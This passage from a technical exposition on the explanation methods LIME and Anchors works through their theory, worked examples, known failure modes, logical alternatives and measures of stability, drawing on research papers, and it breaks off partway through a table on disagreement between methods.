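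They also studied linear models that use TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 times the model's coefficient times the word's TF-IDF score. The factor exceeds 1 because the scores are rescaled to a fixed total length, so deleting some words raises the scores of the remaining words. Since the factor is nearly the same for every word, LIME ranks the words correctly.

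For images, Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels in a given shape are bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape is spread over *p* patches, each of them gets about 1/2^(*p*−1) when the kernel is wide. With five patches that is 0.06, although hiding any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0. The weight is small because in most copies another part of the shape is hidden too.

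The weight of a patch also depends on what LIME replaces it with. For a linear model, the weight is the sum, over the patch's pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the original pixel and its replacement. Since the default replacement is the patch's own average colour, a patch of uniform colour does not change and gets no weight, even if the model relies on it. Most patches are fairly even in colour, so the default replacement mostly removes texture.

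For models whose output changes smoothly with the pixels, LIME's weights also resemble the values given by integrated gradients, a method that uses the model's internals. Integrated gradients measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel at many steps between a replacement image and the original, then multiplies the average by the pixel's change between the two images. Garreau and Mardaoui added up these values within each patch and compared the top five patches with LIME's for 1,000 images per dataset. The overlap, calculated as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a 12-layer network and 0.35 for InceptionV3. An overlap of 0.05 would be expected by chance. The two methods therefore agree well on simple networks and share two or three of their top five patches on a large one. This connection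 doesn't hold for random forests, whose output is constant within each box-shaped region of the input space and therefore has a gradient of zero there. The comparison doesn't show which method is more faithful when they disagree.

### Applicants who do not exist

An advantage of sampling a table's features independently is that the weight of any feature the black box never uses approaches zero as the number of copies grows. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this, and their proof depends on independent sampling. The surrogate described earlier matched the bank's secret model by using years in the job instead of missed payments. With enough copies, LIME would not make that mistake, because it would create applicants with a clean record and a new job, and the bank's model would rate their risk as low.

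The disadvantage is that the explanation partly depends on outputs that no real applicant will ever get. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have both a short credit history and a new job, and the other half have neither. The training data contain no mixed cases, so training has not corrected the model's outputs for them.

| Credit history | Job | In the data? | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
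| Short | New | Yes | 0.30 |
| Short | Old | No | 0.90 |
| Long | New | No | 0.10 |
| Long | Old | Yes | 0.10 |

For an applicant in the first row, with equal proximity weights, LIME gives the short credit history a weight of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the new job a weight of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. This suggests that her new job counts strongly in her favour. That is true of the bank's model, but it depends on the model's output of 0.90 for a kind of applicant the bank has never seen. The result might be useful to a developer looking for strange behaviour, but it is useless to the applicant as an account of how the model separates people like her from others.

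### Features that matter for only some inputs

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested LIME on models with independent features, so unrealistic combinations of feature values could not have caused its errors. Their simplest model has six features with values between −1 and 1. It outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂ if *x*₆ is zero or less, and *x*₃ + *x*₄ otherwise. They left out *x*₆, which selects the formula, and checked how many of the two features in each input's sum were among LIME's highest-ranked.

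Over 50 runs, LIME found 53% of them. On two more complicated models of the same kind, it found 43% and 44%. A method that ranks features once for the whole dataset found 50% on all three models.

The theory for tables explains how this can happen. Take an input with *x*₁ = 0.2, *x*₃ = 0.9 and *x*₆ = −0.3, for which the model uses *x*₁ and ignores *x*₃. At the documented default width, copies with a negative *x*₆ have only 52% of the total proximity weight, so LIME gives the two formulas almost equal importance. The value 0.9 is also further from the average than 0.2. LIME's weights are about 0.17 for *x*₁ and 0.48 for *x*₃, so *x*₃ ranks far above *x*₁ even though it plays no part in this prediction.

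A feature with a large LIME weight may therefore have had no role in the prediction that the weight is supposed to explain. This is consistent with the proof about unused features, since the model does use *x*₃ for other inputs. Amoukou and Brunel's theorem concerns SHAP-style values, so their evidence about LIME comes from these simulations, in which the model switches abruptly between formulas. LIME might make fewer errors on a model that changes more gradually.

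Users can try to make LIME more local with a narrower kernel or more bins, but both leave fewer copies to learn from. With ten bins instead of four, only one copy in 100,000 would match the bank's applicant on all five features. LIME can also work without bins, which removes the errors caused by treating everyone in a bin alike.

Amoukou and Brunel propose replacing LIME with R-LOCO, which measures how much worse the prediction for each record becomes when a model lacks a given feature. It then groups records with similar results and uses each group's average as the explanation for every record in it. On the three test models, R-LOCO found 97%, 86% and 67% of the relevant features. These are large improvements, but the test models consist of regions with different formulas, which is the structure R-LOCO is designed to detect.

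R-LOCO was also tested on two real datasets, where nobody knows which features truly matter. The test set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the predictions worsened. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the California data it was best at picking the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better beyond those. Setting features to zero can produce unrealistic inputs, a weakness this test shares with LIME.

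R-LOCO also has trouble with correlated features. In the bank's test data, years in the job predict the secret model's output as well as missed payments do. A model without missed payments would lose no accuracy on those six applicants, so R-LOCO would give no importance to the only feature the bank's model uses.

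## How does Anchors find its rules, and what do they guarantee?

A LIME explanation does not state which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader might then expect "not" to count in a film's favour in other reviews, but in "not good" it has the opposite effect.

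Anchors gives a rule: if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model predicts "positive". The rule applies only to reviews that contain both words, so readers know when not to use it.

### Precision and coverage

A rule *A* is a set of conditions that the original input *x* satisfies, such as "the word 'bad' is present" or "the FICO score is at most 649". *A*(*z*) is 1 if an altered copy *z* satisfies all of them, and 0 otherwise. The copies come from a perturbation distribution *D*, and *D*(*z*|*A*) is the distribution of copies that satisfy the rule.

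The precision of a rule is the share of these copies that get the same prediction as the original:

prec(*A*) = the probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), for *z* drawn from *D*(*z*|*A*)

Its coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy it:

cov(*A*) = the probability that *A*(*z*) = 1, for *z* drawn from *D*

The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95.

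The review "not bad" from the account of LIME shows how this works. Suppose a score above 0.5 counts as positive, and each word outside the rule disappears with probability ½. Then only the full review is positive, because the other versions score 0.4, 0.1 and exactly 0.5.

| Rule | Versions that satisfy it | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | All four | 0.25 | 1 |
| "not" | "not bad", "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
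| "bad" | "not bad", "bad" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" and "bad" | "not bad" | 1 | 0.25 |

Only the last rule is an anchor. It shows that the two words work together, which LIME's separate weights of 0.5 and 0.2 could not. But it leaves out the size of the score, so reviews that score 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "positive".

Nobody can run the model on every possible copy, so Anchors has to estimate precision from a sample. It therefore asks for a rule that satisfies

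P(prec(*A*) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

and, among such rules, for the one with the highest coverage. With τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the formula contains two separate allowances for error. An anchor may fail on up to 5% of the copies that satisfy it. In addition, there is a chance of up to 5% that the sample was misleading and the anchor fails more often than that.

### The search

A review with 35 different words has about 34 billion possible rules, so Anchors builds rules up one condition at a time:

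1. Start with the empty rule, which every copy satisfies.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition that is true of the original input, in every possible way. Discard any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far.
3. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates and keep the best *B*.
4. Check whether any of these *B* rules is an anchor, and remember the one with the highest coverage.
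5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates remain, then return the remembered anchor.

Discarding rules in step 2 is safe because adding a condition to a rule can only lower its coverage. Keeping several rules at once is called beam search. A search that kept only one rule could never undo a bad early choice, and would miss pairs of conditions that work well only together.

Giving every candidate rule the same large sample in step 3 could take a huge number of model runs. Ribeiro and colleagues instead treat the step as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and wants to find the best one in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. To play it, Anchors draws a copy that satisfies the rule and runs the black box on it. The play wins if the prediction is the same as for the original.

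The algorithm for choosing which machine to play, KL-LUCB, keeps an estimate of each rule's precision with an upper and a lower confidence bound. In the simplest case, where only one rule is to survive, it repeats two steps:

- Find the rule *A* with the highest estimate, and the rival *A′* with the highest upper bound.
- Draw one more copy for each and update their bounds.

The algorithm stops when the upper bound of *A′* is no more than ε above the lower bound of *A*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the precision of *A* is then within ε of the best candidate's. Much weaker candidates get few samples because their upper bounds soon drop below those of the strongest ones. A similar version selects the best *B* rules.

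In step 4, Anchors keeps sampling a rule until its lower bound is above τ or its upper bound is below τ. Rules closer to the threshold need more samples. When τ is 0.95, even a perfect rule needs 59 copies to pass a simple test at the 95% level, because 59 copies in a row would all agree with the original about 4.8% of the time if the rule's precision were only 0.95. A rule whose copies agree 96% of the time needs about 2,700. KL-LUCB needs more copies than this simple test because it compares many rules and checks them repeatedly.

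Ribeiro and colleagues used *B* = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and did not study how much the results depend on these settings. Each explanation in their paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

### Do the rules hold for new inputs?

Before running a study with 26 people, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who saw one explanation and applied it to new records. They used datasets on income, rearrest and Lending Club loans, and trained a logistic regression, a model of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each. A simulated user given an anchor made predictions only for records that satisfied the rule.

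It is less obvious when to apply a LIME explanation. A "naive" user applies LIME's linear model to every record. A "tuned" user applies it only when it gives a probability above some threshold, which the researchers chose so that this user would be right as often as the user with an anchor. The results for the boosted trees were as follows:

| Dataset | Precision, anchor | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchor | Coverage, tuned LIME |
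|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Rearrest | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, precision was 93.4% to 99.7% with anchors and 65.7% to 81.0% with naive use of LIME. Neither method had consistently higher coverage once the LIME user had a tuned threshold. Real users could not tune the threshold this way, because the researchers looked at the test data to tune it and the right value varied from 67% to 91%.

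Comparing anchors with the naive user is a weak test, because LIME's developers never claimed that one explanation fits every record. The anchors' own precision is more informative. The formal guarantee applies to altered copies of a record, but the anchors were tested on real records that the search had not seen, and their average precision still fell below 95% in only two of the nine cases.

Requiring high precision reduces coverage. The average anchor for the neural network trained on the rearrest data applied to 1.1% of test records. Showing the user several anchors helps if the anchors overlap little, and Ribeiro and colleagues adapted LIME's submodular pick to choose them. Ten anchors chosen this way for the boosted trees covered about half of the rearrest records.

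### A guarantee about altered copies

The precision of an anchor depends on how Anchors makes the copies. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the anchor's patches and laid another picture over the rest. The network Inception-V3 still classified some of the resulting images as "beagle" with over 90% confidence, although they showed parts of a beagle underwater, in the sky or on a human body. This reveals something about the network, but such images would not come from a camera, so a precision measured on them does not carry over to ordinary photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues call these copies quite unrealistic and list finding better ones as an open problem.

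For text, Anchors replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech, so the copies remain coherent sentences. This worked well on a system that answers questions about pictures. The system answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word "What". It still answered "dog" to one of the copies, "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

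Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the official code instead replaces each word outside the rule with a blank token by default, independently and with probability ½. The official release can also fill the gaps using a language model, but it doesn't include replacement by similar words. The documentation of Alibi, an open-source library with its own version of Anchors, lists all three options.

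With blank tokens, every copy is the original review with some words missing. A precision of 0.97 then means that 97% of such copies get the same prediction as the original. It provides no evidence about reviews that contain other words. But the Alibi documentation says the rule "not good" ensures a negative prediction whatever else the review contains.

The default also makes coverage depend only on the number of words in a rule, because all the words of a *k*-word rule remain in 1/2^*k* of the copies. The shortest rule therefore always has the highest coverage, and the official code looks for the shortest one. This coverage doesn't measure how many real reviews contain the words.

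### Which words get into a rule

Lopardo and colleagues worked out which rules an idealised version of Anchors would choose for simple models. Their version checks every possible rule, takes the shortest ones that reach the required precision, and picks the most precise of those. On simple if-then models, the official code gave the same results.

Anchors can omit a word that the prediction depends on if the text repeats that word often enough. Suppose a model predicts "positive" if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", the anchor is "very" and "good". With a fifth "very", the anchor shrinks to "good". Anchors blanks out each occurrence separately, so all four disappear in 1 of 16 copies, which gives the rule "good" a precision of 93.75%. All five disappear in only 1 of 32 copies, which raises the precision to 96.9%. LIME doesn't have this problem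 because it deletes all occurrences of a word together.

Another result is about linear classifiers that use TF-IDF scores. Each word *j* has a coefficient λⱼ and a rarity

*v*ⱼ = ln((*N* + 1)/(*N*ⱼ + 1)) + 1

where *N* is the number of documents and *N*ⱼ is the number that contain the word. Anchors adds words in order of λⱼ*v*ⱼ, starting with the highest, until the rule is precise enough. For example, suppose that in 999 reviews "good" appears in 299 and has a coefficient of 2, while "superb" appears in 9 and has a coefficient of 1. The products are 4.4 and 5.6, so "superb" enters first. This is a sensible order, since λⱼ*v*ⱼ is the amount that one occurrence of the word adds to the classifier's total.

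The derivation relies on approximations, so Lopardo and colleagues tested it on logistic regressions. They compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. The average overlap, measured as it was earlier for image patches, was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp reviews and 0.32 for IMDB film reviews. For reviews that the model classified with less than 75% confidence, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When the model is very confident, many short rules reach 95% precision, and the one the user sees is largely due to chance.

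For neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues replaced the coefficient with the network's sensitivity to a small change in the word's score. The overlaps were again moderate, from 0.45 to 0.76, and mostly higher for uncertain predictions. In a smaller test on 50 restaurant reviews, a language model filled the gaps and the overlap was 0.83, so the pattern isn't limited to blank tokens.

Anchors can leave important words out of its rule even when it works as intended. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) used a model that predicts "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave each a positive weight, with the highest for "good". Anchors returned only "good", because that word is enough for a positive prediction. They also found that LIME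 was better at identifying the words that contribute most in logistic regressions. LIME took under a second per IMDB review, while Anchors took 34 seconds on average.

### Can a rule name a feature that the model ignores?

The answer depends on whether Anchors draws the free features without regard to the fixed ones. Take the bank's secret model, which uses only missed payments, and the six applicants on whom years in the job predicted its output equally well. The bank rejects the two applicants with at least two missed payments, and they are also the two with less than two years in their jobs. There are two ways to calculate the precision of a rule for applicant E, who was rejected:

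| Rule for E | Precision if copies come only from records that satisfy the rule | Precision if the other features come from any record |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two or more missed payments | 1 | 1 |
| Less than two years in the job | 1 | 0.33 |

In the middle column, "less than two years in the job" is a perfect anchor, although the model never uses that feature. It has the same coverage as the true rule, so nothing in Anchors would favor one over the other.

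In the right-hand column, the false rule is no better than a rule with no conditions. In general, if the free features are independent of the fixed ones, a condition on a feature the model ignores doesn't affect anything the model uses, so it lengthens the rule without raising its precision. As with LIME, the drawback is that this independence produces copies of applicants who could hardly exist.

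For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues write that they fix the rule's conditions and draw the rest of the row as a whole from a validation dataset, which keeps the free features realistic in relation to each other. If the rest of the row can come from any record, the right-hand column applies. If it must come from a record that satisfies the rule, which is the literal meaning of *D*(*z*|*A*), the middle column applies.

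The same difficulty can arise in text when a language model fills in the missing words, because it generates words that fit the ones Anchors has kept. Suppose a classifier ignores the word "Oscar". A language model may surround "Oscar" with praise, and the classifier will respond to the praise, so "Oscar" could become an anchor.

Such a rule can still help predict decisions about real applicants as long as the correlation lasts, but E cannot use it to work out what to change.

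Even with independent copies, the approximate search can make mistakes. Lopardo and colleagues proved that their exhaustive version never produces an anchor containing a word that the classifier ignores. They then ran the official code 100 times on a classifier with a coefficient of zero for "indie", and the word appeared in four of the most frequent anchors. They attribute this to the search procedure. It could happen, for example, if a rule falls just short of the threshold and adding "indie" gives it a new sample and another chance to pass by luck.

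Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, give an example with a table. Their model sorts animals into seven classes by asking one question per class and choosing the class with the highest score:

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.055 | 0.008 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.285 | −0.055 |
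| Bug | Six legs? | 0.184 | −0.055 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.195 | −0.055 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.055 | 0.109 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.362 | −0.054 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.029 | −0.045 |

For a pit viper, which the model classifies as a reptile, Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". The model does not use hair or teeth. Hair and milk usually occur together in animals, so their correlation in the sampled copies could explain part of the mistake, as could the search method. The rule is also too weak to guarantee the classification. A toad in the same dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail.

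### Long, empty and conflicting rules

If a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary, almost any change can reverse it, so the anchor has to fix nearly every feature. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a married high-school graduate to whom a model gives a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. The anchor fixes nine of the twelve features, including his age bracket, race, occupation and country, and leaves only type of employer, capital gains and weekly hours free. A reader learns that the prediction is fragile, but not which features raise or lower the predicted probability. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more helpful here.

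The opposite can happen when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a bank's model accepts 97% of applicants, the empty rule already has a precision of about 0.97 for anyone it accepts, so the explanation has no conditions. According to the Alibi documentation, this is typical of very imbalanced datasets. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided the problem by training their boosted trees on balanced data.

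Two anchors can also contradict each other. "The food was not good, but the service was not bad" satisfies both the rule "not" and "bad", which predicts "positive", and the rule "not" and "good", which predicts "negative". Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely because each rule has high precision, and they suggest raising the threshold if one occurs. But Anchors measures each rule's precision on copies of a different review. If the copies are made by replacing words with blank tokens, copies of a review without the word "good" will never contain it, so both rules could have a precision of 1 and still conflict on a third review.

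Numerical features cause another problem. Anchors divides them into bins, as LIME does, so a condition fixes only the bin, not the exact value. Suppose a model accepts everyone who earns at least $35,000, and an accepted applicant with an income of $38,000 is in the bin from $25,000 to $41,000. If incomes are spread evenly across the bin, only 37.5% of the copies in it are accepted. Even a rule with every possible condition therefore has a precision of 0.375, although a rule that matched the input exactly would always be an anchor. When no rule reaches the threshold, Alibi returns one that misses it, according to its documentation, so users should check the reported precision. Alibi also supplies examples of copies that satisfy the rule but get a different prediction.

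### Rules with a logical guarantee

Some researchers use proof instead of sampling. An abductive explanation is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Removing any value from the set would lose the guarantee. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines these explanations for numerical features with stated lower and upper bounds, and notes that one input can have several.

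Ignatiev and colleagues compute these explanations for boosted trees. They translate the trees into logical formulas and use a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that none exist. Their method starts with every feature fixed at its value in the input. It then frees one feature at a time and uses the solver to check whether any combination of values for the free features would change the prediction. If so, the method fixes that feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free.

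For a bear in the animal example, the result is the single condition "milk". Milk gives "mammal" a score of 0.362, and no other class can score above 0.285. For the pit viper, the result has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Each excludes one of the other six classes. Features that the model ignores never remain in such an explanation, because letting them vary does not change the prediction.

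Ignatiev and colleagues then used the solver to look for counterexamples to anchors, meaning inputs that satisfy the rule but get a different prediction. They trained boosted trees on five datasets and checked an anchor for every distinct record:

| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions, anchor | Average conditions, abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
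| Lending Club | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These percentages show that most of these anchors are not strictly sufficient, so it would be wrong to tell a refused borrower that nothing else in the application could have mattered. They do not show that Anchors violated its guarantee. An anchor with 96% precision is correct by the method's own definition, but it fails this test if there is one counterexample anywhere among the possible inputs, even if that counterexample is a combination of values that no real person has. Similarly, the pit viper's explanation includes "no legs" to exclude six-legged bugs, although no animal with a backbone has six legs.

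Proof requires access to the model's formula, so an outsider cannot use this method on a secret model. It also takes more computation. For four of the datasets, checking an anchor took less than 0.2 seconds on average, and repairing a faulty one took less than half a second. For the German credit data, which has 21 features, a repair took about 8 seconds and finding the shortest possible explanation took 63 seconds. Even the easier task of finding an explanation from which no condition can be removed is NP-hard.

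Neural networks are harder still, because each solver query involves the whole network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation by starting with a much smaller network, designed so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. It then refines the small network step by step until the explanation is minimal. A user can stop early with an explanation that is sufficient but longer than necessary. *FAME* (2026) reports the first explanations of a related, approximate kind for a ResNet, a type of deep image classifier, on small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, where exact methods are intractable. These explanations may also include unnecessary features, but the method can estimate how far they are, at worst, from a minimal explanation.

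## Do the explanations change when they should not?

LIME draws altered copies of an applicant's data at random, so two runs on the same applicant can list different features. An explanation can also change when the applicant's data changes trivially or when the analyst uses SHAP instead of LIME. Drawing more copies removes the differences between repeated runs, but not those between LIME and SHAP.

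### Repeated runs

Suppose LIME makes 5,000 copies of a row in a table, with the default four bins and equal proximity weights, and the black box's outputs scatter around the linear model with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each weight then varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0065. This hardly matters for a weight of 0.3, but two features whose weights would settle at 0.050 and 0.045 with enough copies swap places in about 29% of runs. If they compete for the last place on the list, a swap changes which feature is included. Reducing the swaps to 1% of runs would take about 92,000 copies.

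Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear black box, the likely distance between LIME's weights and their limits is at most proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of copies, so quadrupling the copies halves this bound. They also ran LIME 20 times, with 1,000 copies per run, on a linear model of Boston house prices with 13 features. The weights clustered around the predicted limits, and roughly did so for a non-linear model too. These results don't cover the selection of *K* features, where a tiny difference between two weights can change what the user sees.

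In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues examined which features LIME selects. They created data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions, with three features determining the category in each region. They then trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point per region, recording the top three features each time. Different runs selected different features. LIME also favoured the features that divide the data into regions, and in three regions it selected these in place of the features that determine the category there. For one of these points, Zhang and colleagues drew the copies from a range ten times narrower, and LIME then selected the right three features. Drawing more copies from the original range would not have fixed that error, because the range was too wide.

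The results varied between datasets. For one newsgroup message, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS and ran LIME 50 times on each of two records. LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. They considered these explanations trustworthy and thought COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features. The second conclusion is weak because, as Rudin warned, an imitation can use race even if the original does not. Repeating LIME on the forest cannot rule this out.

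Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same explanation every time, but it only hides the problem, because another seed might give a different explanation. A user who wants to know how much the explanation varies has to run LIME several times and compare. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two scores for this, both from 0 to 100:

- The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of features that two runs have in common. If three runs list {missed payments, debts, income}, {missed payments, debts, job} and {missed payments, debts, income}, the three pairs share 2/3, 1 and 2/3 of their features, so the VSI is 78.
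- The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the weights. It puts a 95% confidence interval around each weight in each run, calculates how often two runs' intervals for the same feature overlap, and averages the result over the features.

The CSI can be high even when the weights are very noisy, because noisy weights have wide intervals. If the intervals are accurate, two of them overlap more than 99% of the time. The user should therefore also check how wide the intervals are.

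Visani and colleagues applied the scores to a model of 56,311 Italian loan applications, with ten runs of LIME and seven features per explanation. For the same applicant, LIME's explanations were stable with one choice of kernel width and regression penalty but varied greatly between runs with another. Calculating the scores took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so there is little reason to skip the check. Visani and colleagues note that a stable explanation may still describe the model inaccurately.

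### Repairs and their costs

DLIME gives the same result every time by using real records instead of randomly altered copies. It groups the training records into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the input, and fits the linear model to the black box's outputs for the records in that cluster. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) point out in *OptiLIME* that the fit is poor where there are few training records. Real records also bring back the correlations that independent sampling removes, so for the bank's six applicants DLIME could name years in the job in every run, even though the secret model never uses it.

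S-LIME still uses random copies, but a statistical test determines how many. If the best candidate's lead over the next feature could be due to chance, S-LIME draws more copies. This takes a lot of computation when two features are nearly tied, as in the example that needed 92,000 copies.

BayesLIME, which Slack, Hilgard, Singh and Lakkaraju introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2021), gives an interval for each weight, so the user can see which differences are too small to trust. It can also estimate how many copies are needed for an interval of a given width. But a narrow interval doesn't protect against a badly chosen kernel width. The similarly named BayLIME combines the copies with the user's prior beliefs about the weights. That makes runs more alike, but Bouyahia and Kalogeratos warn in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) that incorrect beliefs can bias the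 explanation.

OptiLIME chooses the kernel width. A wider kernel makes the weights steadier but the linear model less accurate. The user therefore sets a target for R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that meets it. On a model of mortality risk with 79 features, the search took 123 seconds for one person and 147 for another. The second person's explanation used a narrower kernel and was less stable, probably because the model is less linear around that person.

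*ITL-LIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supplements a small dataset with records from a larger one. For example, it explained diabetes predictions for 763 people in the Virgin Islands using 96,738 records from the mainland United States. For each patient, it finds a cluster of similar mainland records and adds the patient's nearest neighbours from the islands. It trains a small neural network to measure how similar each record is to the patient, then fits a linear model to the black box's outputs for these records, giving more weight to the more similar ones.

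They compared the methods on four small datasets with two black boxes each, using 40 inputs per dataset. The table shows the lowest and highest averages among the eight combinations of dataset and black box.

| Method | Agreement of top three features between runs | Sensitivity to small input changes | Fidelity (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79–0.92 | 0.88–1.28 | 0.75–0.81 |
| S-LIME | 0.94–1.00 | 0.79–0.94 | 0.81–0.86 |
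| BayLIME | 0.95–1.00 | 0.76–0.93 | 0.81–0.88 |
| DLIME | 1.00 | 0.75–0.92 | 0.84–0.88 |
| ITL-LIME | 1.00 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89–0.92 |

Agreement is the same measure as the earlier overlap between lists of image patches, so two lists of three features that share two score 0.5. LIME's lowest score, 0.79, would result if about 42% of pairs of runs differed by one feature and the rest matched. AUC measures how well the linear model separates inputs that the black box puts in different categories, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lower sensitivity is better.

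ITL-LIME did best overall, but Raza and colleagues tested their own method on the kind of data it was designed for. The method also needs a large related dataset with the same features, which many users don't have, and it has to train a network for each explanation.

### Nearly identical inputs

Two applicants who differ by a few dollars of income should usually get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured whether they do. If *e*(*x*) is the list of weights for input *x*, their measure is

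*L*(*x*) = the maximum of ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x′*)‖ / ‖*x* − *x′*‖ over all *x′* within a distance ε of *x*

The bars denote the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their weights are 0.3 apart, the ratio is 3. *L* is the largest such ratio near *x*, found by an automated search. It is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. No single cutoff for *L* suits every purpose, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare methods.

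In an example with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. The researchers also added slight noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations did, and LIME's changed dramatically. Methods that use the model's internals were more stable overall, but their explanations could also change. The researchers searched for altered versions of a photograph of a dog and found one that was almost indistinguishable from the original. The probability of "bull mastiff" fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked remarkably different.

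The sensitivity column in the table above uses the same measure, and it shows that LIME was still the most sensitive of those methods in 2025. Some of this sensitivity may again come from variation between runs. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and random sampling alone moves the weights by 0.01, the ratio is already 1.

LIME's bins can also make explanations change when they should not. In the earlier example of a linear model with four bins from −10 to 10, a slope of 1 gives LIME weights of −3.3 just below zero and +3.3 just above it. The model's outputs for −0.01 and 0.01 differ by 0.02, but the ratio in *L* is over 300.

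### Is the model itself unstable?

An unstable explanation may correctly describe an unstable model, and there is some theoretical support for this. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if a model's output changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, its exact SHAP values change by at most 2√*d* · *L*, where *d* is the number of features. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a similar limit for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. That limit is the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is how widely C-LIME scatters its copies. For these methods, large changes in the explanation require a steep model. Ordinary LIME has no such limit, because its weights can jump even when the model is a straight line, as the example with the bins shows.

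A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. In the model that Amoukou and Brunel used to test LIME, the sign of *x*₆ decides which two features the model uses, so two almost identical inputs on either side of zero can depend on different features even when they get the same output. An explainer with a low *L* at that point would be wrong about at least one of them. An explainer that gave every input the same weights would have a perfect *L* of zero but be useless.

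Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see everything that influenced the output, including noise the model picked up. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data needs the features the model uses consistently, so the explanation should perhaps be even more stable than the model. A rejected applicant has needs closer to the developer's, since she wants the actual reasons for her refusal.

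In practice, a less robust method can also be more accurate. In the tests on simple models reported in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, LIME was the least robust of three methods, but its weights were the closest to the features' true contributions.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a less strict measure they call regularity, which is the average similarity between an input's explanation and those of its nearest neighbours in the data. A user who wants to know what typically happens to similar applicants may find this more informative than *L*, which depends on the single worst neighbour.

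### Different methods, same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the sizes of the weights were not comparable between methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

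The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose LIME gives an applicant's missed payments a weight of 0.30, her debts 0.12 and her income −0.08, while another method gives them 0.25, −0.06 and −0.10.

| Measure | What it calculates | Example |
|---|---|---|
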